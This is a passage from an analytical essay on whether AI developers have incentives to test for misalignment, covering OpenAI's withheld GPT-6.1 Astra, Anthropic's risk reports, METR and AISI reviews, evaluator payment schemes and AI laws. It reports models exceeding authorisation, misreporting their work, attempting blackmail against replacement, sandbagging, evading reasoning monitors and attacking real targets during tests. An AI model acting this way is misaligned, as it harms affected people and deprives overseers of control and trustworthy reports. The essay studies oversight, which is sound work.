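The evidence against the model came from OpenAI's own tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users, according to *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the Journal's report, which added that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did worse in two unnamed safety evaluations. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray,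 2026) reports that the model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back for further directions. These faults are clearly misalignment, though they fall far short of a lasting aim incompatible with human control. Jain said the model had improved in some other areas.

Jain said a model must meet the standard before OpenAI releases it to users, but gave no pass mark in these statements. Setting one would be difficult because of a trade-off Jain also described. A model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up when it meets an obstacle, while a more persistent model may exceed its authorisation to get round it. The comparisons with the previous model suggest that the standard was at least partly relative, requiring a new model to behave no worse than the one it replaces. Such a standard is easy to apply, but a badly behaved model could meet it if the previous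 model behaved just as badly.

OpenAI's written policy left its executives a lot of discretion. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, such as helping to build weapons, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of its behavior. Under the framework, an internal group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company has since called the original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

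OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the strongest version of the prediction, that a developer with a valuable model to sell won't run tests that could stop the sale. OpenAI ran such tests and acted on the results. The decision is weaker evidence about rule-in standards, because OpenAI doesn't seem to have been following one: nobody had to demonstrate that the model was dangerous before the company would hold it back. OpenAI instead required the model to clear a bar, which is closer to a rule-out standard with the developer as its own judge. Critics of rule-in standards would expect a developer in that position to test.

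### What the finding cost

According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, OpenAI said it would use the same base model (the underlying network, before the later training that shapes its behaviour) for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was between 17 and 47 days after GPT-6.1 was due, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned to release it.

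The finding seems to have caused a delay and an awkward conference, but not the loss of the release's full value. In the worked example, testing was worthwhile for the developer because the repair was cheap enough.

A delay of a few weeks is long compared with the time between AI releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, so the delay was between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the time that GPT-6 Astra was the company's leading public model. But OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra during the delay, so it lost only any extra revenue the newer model would have brought in.

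It is less clear that OpenAI repaired the faults. In its safety overview for GPT-6.2, the company reported that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the overview point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The omissions are close to one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The fault may have been worse in GPT-6.1, OpenAI may have accepted it this time because other things had improved, or the company may have changed its standard for release. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to tell.

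The overview also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models improve. This seems right for null results, because finding no misalignment is weaker evidence when the test is less likely to detect it.

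### Why OpenAI had reason to look

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after two incidents that summer involving its models. In July, some of them escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in what OpenAI called an "unprecedented cyber incident". Another model accessed an Australian health database. When OpenAI announced that it was slowing development, TechSpot noted that just over a week earlier Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that failed to slow down. The week before it cancelled Astra, OpenAI also said it would temporarily stop training its top models on tasks involving external tools.

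By September, OpenAI could expect outsiders to notice if it released a model that exceeded its authorisation, and to judge it harshly. It probably stood to lose much more from any harm its models caused than it had in the spring. The environmental record supports the same conclusion, if Short and Toffel are right about the effect of enforcement. A developer with an uneventful summer might have behaved differently.

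Customers gave OpenAI another reason, because someone who hands an AI agent a day's work will care a great deal if it exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. In this case, a safety fault was also a product fault. The argument is weaker for misalignment that customers don't notice or mind, such as a model that harms strangers while serving its user well. Customers can also create the opposite incentive. Jackson reports that some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic's models.

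Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a stunt to impress investors, but pointed out that investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk about model safety. If the cancellation was advertising, it was expensive and risky. The simple argument about incentives also leaves out that many people who work on AI believe it is dangerous. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said of GPT-6 Astra, "I am very worried astra is sandbagging/self-sabotaging" on safety tasks it dislikes, according to the newsletter Transformer. (Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming.) A company whose staff will say such things in public would find it hard to stay ignorant without anyone noticing.

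Reputation gives developers reasons both to look for misalignment and to avoid looking. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and a company can't easily make that claim without tests. The launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test based on the Hugging Face incident, which checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

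That is a large improvement on the failure that OpenAI already knew about. But the UK AI Security Institute reported later in September that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The two results don't contradict each other, because the scenarios were different, but they show that a model can score very well on a relevant test and still have a serious fault. Marketing gives a company a reason to run tests, especially those it expects its model to pass.

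A delay hurts a developer less if its rivals slow down too. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to "pace the frontier", with independent monitoring and regulation across the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the proposal, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dismissed the need for a coordinated slowdown. Jackson thought the companies trailing the leaders had the strongest incentive to rush past safety concerns.

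### What Anthropic published about its own models

Anthropic has published unflattering results about its models for longer than most of its rivals. In May 2025, its system card for Claude Opus 4 (the testing report that accompanies a new model) described the blackmail scenario. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even though the emails said that its replacement would share its values. In October 2026, Anthropic published its own assessment of an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

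Anthropic staged the blackmail scenario and published the result in the same document that announced the model's safety results at release. A company determined to avoid bad news would have done neither, but this finding did not block the release, so Anthropic had less reason to avoid it.

Anthropic's record therefore shows that a developer will look for misalignment and report it when the developer still decides whether to release the model. We can't infer that it would look as hard if a regulator had to stop the release of any model that attempted blackmail. The current reports may be candid partly because they have few consequences, so making findings binding could reduce that candour.

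Rivals can also report unwelcome findings. Their testers lose nothing if a finding stops the release, and may even gain. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published what they found, as VentureBeat reported. Both companies found that models trained to reason before answering resisted attempts to talk them out of their safety rules, while general chat models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse.

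OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The missing card doesn't show that OpenAI skipped the tests, and the later finding was about misuse, not misalignment. Still, a company that decides which of its models get a system card can leave out a model that needed one.

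### Which developers report misalignment tests, and how fully

By 2026, OpenAI was reporting on misalignment at length. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to about 23 pages, and a further 27 or so deal with whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. The tests cover:

- whether the model respects warnings, and decisions by an automatic reviewer;
- whether it cheats on a hard hacking problem when someone has left a tempting shortcut;
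- whether it deceives users about its programming work or about a broken search tool;
- how it behaves in realistic workplaces, and whether it communicates with other AI agents when it shouldn't;
- whether it reasons about being tested, or behaves well only because it thinks it is.

The card also includes evaluations by two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, and a forecast of misbehaviour based on simulated use. OpenAI has continued the practice for later models. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several of the same tests for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

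Anthropic's system cards cover similar topics, and since early 2026 the company has also written separate reports on the risk of its models sabotaging people's work.

Other large developers reported much less in 2025. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 described tests of whether the model had the skills to deceive its overseers, rather than whether it tended to. xAI's model card for Grok 4 gave scores for dishonesty and sycophancy. Meta's model card for Llama 4 covered weapons, child safety and cyberattacks, and included no tests for misalignment. These reports are old by the field's standards, so they are better evidence of how uneven the practice was in 2025 than of what each company does now.

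In 2025, the leading AI developers in general reported the most about misalignment in their models. Incentives alone don't explain this, because these developers should have the most to lose from a finding. Perhaps the companies that report most have more safety researchers, or customers who ask more questions. They may also have more misalignment to find, because they do more to train their models to act on their own.

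### What the reports leave out

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman looked at how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported their tests for dangerous capabilities. The companies concluded that their models' capabilities were safe enough, but usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion, even though the models often seemed to do well on the tests. Stein-Perlman also complained that the companies had not got the best performance out of their models, and had not published enough for outsiders to judge how much this mattered.

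That criticism is about capabilities, but it applies with at least as much force to misalignment, where null results are even harder to interpret.

A second criticism comes from *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), which found that leading developers rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards. Testing before indicates how the model would behave if the safeguards failed or someone removed them, while testing afterwards is a better guide to what ordinary users will encounter. With only one kind of test, a reader can't tell whether a good result comes from a well-behaved model or from a filter that catches a badly behaved one. OpenAI's 48% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, comes from a model without its production safeguards, so it doesn't measure how often the version customers used would have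 gone too far.

Developers have sometimes reported weaknesses in their own testing. In October 2024, Anthropic (2023) reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles the risks of more capable models. It found that some of its capability tests had not used basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. One round of tests was also three days late. Anthropic thought it probably had not substantially underestimated its models. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush.

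By Anthropic's own account, this testing was shallow, and it was shallow in a way that favours release. The cause looks much more like haste than strategic ignorance. Anthropic said it had delayed a round of tests to improve them, and it told the public about the missing techniques, which a company that wanted to stay ignorant would be unlikely to do. But outsiders would have seen the same test results whether the cause was haste or strategic ignorance.

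OpenAI wrote in GPT-6 Astra's system card that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Transformer reports that researchers saw some potential for a misaligned model to mislead them this way. A critic on an AI safety forum complained that, as far as they could tell, the card gave comparisons for only three evaluations of how often GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor reasoned about being tested. The missing comparisons matter because a drop in bad behaviour means less if the model has become better at spotting tests.

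Developers do correct their reports. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI (2026) revised some health results for GPT-6 Astra because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly, and added scores on updated versions of some alignment tests. This was much faster than the 20 years it took to correct the published record on the oldest antidepressants, but the model had already been out for 19 days.

### Ruling out a threshold

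Anthropic's policy originally required the company to adopt stricter safeguards if a model crossed certain thresholds. One threshold, AI R&D-4, concerned a model's ability to automate AI research. Once a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case that identified the most pressing misalignment risks and explained how it had dealt with them.

This arrangement combined the two standards. The company had to argue that its model was safe, as under a rule-out standard, but only after it had decided that the model was capable enough to require such an argument. So it had some incentive to conclude that the model was not capable enough.

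In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross the threshold. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and that the assessments it relied on were "more subjective than we would like". It then published a sabotage risk report for the model anyway. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

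Anthropic promised to write the report even though its own ruling had excused it from doing so, which the argument about incentives wouldn't predict. But the promise also made it less important whether the ruling, a difficult and subjective judgement, was correct, since Anthropic would write the report either way.

Two weeks later the company rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 replaced much of the old structure with published safety goals and with Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all of its deployed models together. Three smaller revisions followed that spring:

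| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold, and states that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and refines when Anthropic updates its assessment of a single model |

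(The trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who help to choose its board.)

### Whether a risk report tests its conclusion or defends it

A risk report is effectively a safety case, so it is open to the confirmation bias that worried Leveson and to the complacency behind the Nimrod safety case. People who have worked on a model for months may well believe it is safe before they start writing the report.

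A report is a better test if its writers say in advance what evidence would change their minds, if someone who didn't write it can reject it, and if it is finished before the company makes its decision. The public version of the Claude Opus 4.6 report came out after the model's system card, so readers could only judge a decision Anthropic had already made, though its executives may have seen an internal version earlier. A Risk Report that covers every deployed model is even less closely tied to the decision about any one of them.

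Anthropic has gone further than the Nimrod's manufacturers did on who can reject a report. Trustees who don't profit from releases can now call for a review and veto the company's choice of reviewer. This constrains the company, because a company that picks its own examiner tends to get a lenient one, as the Gujarat auditors showed. Outside review can also reveal disagreements. In November 2026, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

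As GovAI's account made clear, even an alarming report need not stop a release under version 3.0 of the policy. The policy relies on companies wanting to avoid embarrassment, and some care about that more than others.

Anthropic also gives its staff ways to object. In March 2026, it published an updated policy that covers reporting breaches, protects those who report them, and lets employees ask informally whether something is a breach. This could matter more than the wording of its published reports, because employees may know which tests the company decided not to run, and outside readers can't learn that from a finished document.

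The reports seem to be partly disclosure and partly advertising. They include results that a pure advertisement would leave out, but the company that wrote them also decided what they should conclude. The most useful evidence would be a risk report that led a company to cancel a planned release. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest example so far, although the company made public only a few statements to journalists.

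### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Companies that disclose problems can expect people to use the disclosures against them. In mid-October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic thought the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

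On 12 November, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices. It cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

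Nobody has shown that the subpoenas or the lawsuit led any developer to test less. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 five days after the nonprofits sued, and still included unwelcome findings, but it had presumably run most of those tests before the suit. If lawyers begin to steer researchers away from certain questions, as former employees say happened at Meta, the change will take more than a few weeks to become visible, if it ever does.

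The two legal actions also create different incentives. Subpoenas for documents about incidents make written records riskier for a company, especially records of problems that outsiders don't yet know about. They give the company less reason to ignore an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which the victim already knows about. The lawsuit draws on executives' public statements, so the easiest way to guard against another like it is for executives to say less. That would deprive the public of warnings without affecting any test.

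Investigators could also make it riskier for a developer not to look for problems. The Commission is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it can ask whether a company had good grounds for telling customers that its model was safe. A developer that had tested its model thoroughly could defend that claim more easily than one that hadn't tested it. Which effect is larger depends on how the Commission treats a company that looked, found a problem and fixed it.

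### Tests that nobody ran

This record includes only tests that someone ran. We know about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI tested it and the press learned of the result, and we know about the blackmail because Anthropic staged the scenario and wrote it up. When a developer decides not to run a test, there is no result to include in a system card or for a journalist to report. A long list of published findings therefore can't show that developers rarely avoid looking for misalignment. Similarly, the 11,000 studies that chemical companies eventually handed over couldn't show how many studies the companies had never done.

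Withholding findings is a separate problem from not looking for them, and a slightly easier one because the information already exists. When OpenAI's model accessed Australian medical data, the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks, according to Jackson.

Incidents can reveal missing tests. OpenAI built its test for exceeding the authorised target after the Hugging Face attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol then failed it 48% of the time. A fault that common would have been easy to find earlier, since five attempts would have about a 96% chance of revealing it if the true rate is 48%. OpenAI may not have thought of the scenario, so this doesn't show that it had been avoiding the question, but the cost of running the test can't have been much of an obstacle.

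Comparing developers' reports with what outsiders find in the same models is another way to estimate what the reports are missing. If outsiders with less access and money keep finding serious faults that a developer's report doesn't mention, the developer is probably testing too little or in the wrong places. This comparison works only for models that outsiders can examine, and it can't show whether a developer missed faults because it didn't want to find them or because it didn't think of the right tests.

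The most direct evidence would be the tests that staff inside the companies proposed and managers turned down, along with the managers' reasons. A developer could publish a list of planned tests before it had any results, as drug companies now do for their trials, so that outsiders could see if a test was cancelled. OpenAI says that its stricter safety requirements are slowing its releases, which gives its managers a growing reason to care which tests are on such a list. If OpenAI had left out the two evaluations on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, the model might well have gone on sale in October with a system card that gave readers no reason to suspect anything.

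## Outside testing and legal duties for AI developers

A developer with little to gain from looking for misalignment might look if its incentives changed. In the worked example, that means lowering the cost of testing or repair, or raising the cost to the developer of releasing a misaligned model. Alternatively, someone else could test the model, whether or not the developer wants to know the result.

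Making tests cheaper would do the least to encourage testing, because most of the developer's loss from testing under a rule-in standard came from the rule that a finding blocks the release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a free tool called optstop, which it says ends a test once the estimates are precise enough. Tools like this help developers that already want to test, but they give no reason to test to a developer that would refuse even a free test.

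### How outside testing changes the developer's choice

The threat of an outside test can make a developer want to run its own test first. In the worked example, a developer with a private cost of harm of 40 and a repair cost of 35 lost 0.2 by testing. Suppose outsiders have an even chance of exposing a misaligned model after release, and exposure would cost the developer another 20 in lost customers. Its private cost of harm rises to 50, and it now gains 0.4 by testing. The threat is much weaker if the developer can't repair the model, because exposure would then have to cost it more than 130 for testing to pay off, which is more than the whole release is worth.

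An outside test before release makes it more likely that misalignment will be detected, whatever the developer does. But if detecting misalignment blocks the release, even a free outside test costs the developer money on average. The developer therefore has the same motive to resist testing that Wagner attributed to chemical companies.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team had company equipment and workspace. Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment for its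 main assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for data analysis. Working without payment removes one of the pressures on the auditors in Gujarat, whose clients paid them directly.

METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic's public risk report in August had said that the research was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which is a threshold in the company's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who didn't work on the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

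The private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. Its central estimate was just below two, with a caveat that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

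Anthropic had the numbers in this case, so it hadn't avoided looking. The problem was closer to one of reassuring evidence, because the public wording was on the comfortable side of a threshold and the private wording wasn't. METR could notice this only because it read both versions. The August statement may still have been true, since METR's own estimate was very uncertain. METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it.

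On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. It had already said it might do so imminently, so METR may not have changed the company's mind. An earlier case is better evidence that METR influenced the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. METR then published an updated review alongside the original, anticipating changes to the company's report.

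METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR could say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and urged Congress to subpoena the full report.

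METR has also reviewed what the August report said about misalignment, but with much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it made no redactions. Even an unused veto matters, because readers who see a favourable review can't tell whether an unfavourable one would have reached them. A company could solve this by announcing each review before it starts, so people would notice if one never appeared.

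Short visits can find faults too. METR's *Updates* report that a staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. Later that year, two people from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system, with a similar result. A few weeks of one or two people's time costs very little compared with a major release, so expense is a poor reason to refuse such a visit.

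### Misconduct in a UK government test

AISI is part of the British government and doesn't need developers' fees, although it has relied on their voluntary cooperation. In July 2026, it discovered that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such behaviour in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. AISI had left internet access on, so the incident also shows that outside testers can create risks.

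The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, which could have given people an excuse to dismiss the result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the scenario in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

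Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. More findings would then count as demonstrations of danger. As in the worked example, this change would make the test more valuable to society but give a developer under a rule-in standard more reason to avoid it.

Anthropic and AISI published their analyses on the same day, so readers could compare the developer's account with the tester's. Such a comparison is harder to arrange when the developer controls all the records.

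### Publishing the evidence

Six weeks before METR published its heavily redacted assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as possible. Responding to discussion of how outsiders could verify developers' safety claims, Cotra wrote that most of these claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them.

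Cotra therefore wants investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses about a risk and finding creative ways to test them. Readers of their published work would still have to trust them not to lie, but could form their own view of the difficult judgements. Publication would also let developers learn from their rivals' methods, which is hard to arrange in private. It would bring in scientists who would be harmed by a catastrophe but have less to gain than company employees from faster AI development.

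Finally, Cotra argues that evidence lets people evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator examines a company and reports only an overall verdict, outsiders can't tell whether it investigated well, and the company can get away with choosing an overly friendly evaluator.

Publishing the evidence would also help readers judge how sensitive the test was, and so how much weight to give a null result. Customers would then have a reason to pay more for a model that had passed a better test. However, litigants and rivals can also read published findings, which can make a developer less willing to give investigators access. Polinsky and Shavell found a similar problem with mandatory disclosure.

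Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR described its methods for investigating the Hugging Face incident but didn't include its prompts. METR's November verdict was unwelcome enough that METR probably wasn't being a friendly evaluator, but readers had to infer this from the verdict because they couldn't check most of the evidence.

### Paying evaluators for vigilance

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) argue in *Both Eyes Open* that motivating an evaluator by paying it for every problem it finds can backfire. They model a market in which AI companies must hire a government-licensed private regulator. The regulator chooses whether to invest in good evaluation, and the companies observe its choice before deciding how safely to behave.

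The table shows an evaluator's profit per company, using invented numbers. In this example, careful evaluation costs 1 per company, a careless evaluator spends nothing and catches nothing, and companies behave safely only if their evaluator is careful.

| Payment rule | Careful evaluator | Careless evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 2 for every company | +1 | +2 |
| 2 for every unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
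| 2 for every company, unless the evaluator missed unsafe conduct | +1 | 0 |

Paying an evaluator a flat fee rewards carelessness. So does paying a bounty for catching unsafe conduct, because a careful evaluator deters that conduct and then has nothing to catch. Bova and colleagues prefer what they call a vigilant incentive, which pays the evaluator for deterring unsafe conduct but withholds the money if the evaluator failed to detect something it should have.

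The government then has to discover what evaluators miss. If it discovered only 40% of the careless evaluator's failures, that evaluator would earn 1.2 on average, more than the careful one. Bova and colleagues therefore say that vigilant incentives require a government that is highly capable of monitoring the market. They also warn that paying too generously can slow down companies whose products pose little risk.

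Their model is about companies that choose to be unsafe, but misalignment can also arise by accident, even when a developer tries hard to prevent it. A careful evaluator would still find some of these accidental faults, so a bounty would be less self-defeating than their model predicts. A bounty would also tempt evaluators to report trivial faults or false alarms. In terms of the worked example, both schemes are meant to raise the test's sensitivity, and both work only if the developer can't choose a lenient evaluator.

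### Tests that developers can't predict

If a developer knows which scenarios an evaluator will use, it can train its model to behave well in those and neglect the others. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study how an evaluator can reward good performance on tasks it hasn't thought of. They prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee this unless the set covers everything that matters.

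One proposed solution is for the evaluator to draw a task at random from a private set. The developer doesn't know what the set contains, so it trains its model on whatever it thinks the evaluator might ask. A developer that knows about dangers the evaluator has missed still has a reason to deal with them if it thinks the evaluator may know about them too. If the developer's beliefs about the likely tasks match what matters to society, its best strategy is also the best one for society.

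A single random task gives a noisy score, so an evaluator would want to use more. But each task also gives away something about the private set. If developers start with accurate beliefs, the guarantee is

shortfall ≤ 4B × m / (m + N),

where N is the number of possible tasks, m is the number the developer has seen, and B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on one task. The shortfall can never exceed B anyway, so the guarantee becomes useless once the developer has seen a third as many tasks as exist. With 3,000 possible tasks, an evaluator using 10 per round reaches this point after 100 rounds. Using 100 per round makes each score about three times as precise, but the guarantee then lasts only 10 rounds. Truong and colleagues show that the evaluator can recover by continually adding kinds of task that it had previously missed.

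Randomising tests addresses a weakness of AISI's and METR's work, which is that developers learn something from each published evaluation. But the theory depends on scores showing how a model really performs, and a misaligned model that recognised tests in general could pass a random one as easily as a published one. Randomisation also gives developers a reason to prepare only if they care about the score, as they would under a rule-out standard or if customers were watching the results.

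### What the law requires

By late 2026, the main laws on the most advanced models required developers to describe and report their testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely resembles SB 53, and it takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives companies a detailed way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta declined.

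| | Testing | Incident reports | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer publishes and follows its own plan for assessing catastrophic risk, and summarises the results when it releases a model | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Bans retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers or breaches, and requires an anonymous internal channel |
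| RAISE Act | Much the same | Within 72 hours | No provisions of its own |
| EU code | State-of-the-art tests for named risks, including loss of control, and usually outside evaluators too | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Expects no retaliation, and yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy |

None of the three sets a minimum sensitivity, number of trials or range of scenarios for misalignment tests. The EU code comes closest, as it calls for companies to draw out a model's full abilities and guard against models deliberately underperforming in tests, but companies decide how much testing is enough. They may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which amounts to a rule-out standard that the developer is the first to apply. They must also give the EU's AI Office a report explaining that judgement.

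SB 53 lets a developer write a modest plan and follow it. The developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but doesn't have to use any. The law is also about catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market would probably not qualify as catastrophic risks.

Penalties add to the developer's private cost of harm, or to the cost of not testing. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. In the worked example, a developer would save $4.1 million by skipping a test it had promised, so it would still gain even if it were certain to pay one maximum fine. New York allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which is much closer in scale to the value of a release.

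Whistleblower protection makes outsiders more likely to learn about a cancelled test. Under SB 53, an employee could report managers who dropped a test that the company's published plan had promised. The law would help much less if the plan had never mentioned the test and skipping it didn't create a serious danger. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early to tell whether it has changed how thoroughly anyone tests.

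### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. The newsletter Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

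Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. If the regulator had to establish danger before blocking a model, that requirement would be close to a rule-in standard, and whether dangerous models were blocked would depend largely on how good the evaluations were and who ran them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like other standards that require developers to rule out danger, it would get them to test, but it would also tempt them to repeat failed tests until they pass unless the regulator saw every attempt.

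The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The evaluators would make testing more sensitive even if the developer didn't want that. Liability would make developers pay more for harm from the kind of misalignment that customers are least likely to punish. If liability didn't depend on what the developer knew, staying ignorant wouldn't avoid it. Poggi and Strulovici's ceiling would still apply, though, because a developer can't pay more in damages than it can afford. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for seven releases at the pace OpenAI set between September and November 2026.

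### Protecting developers that find something

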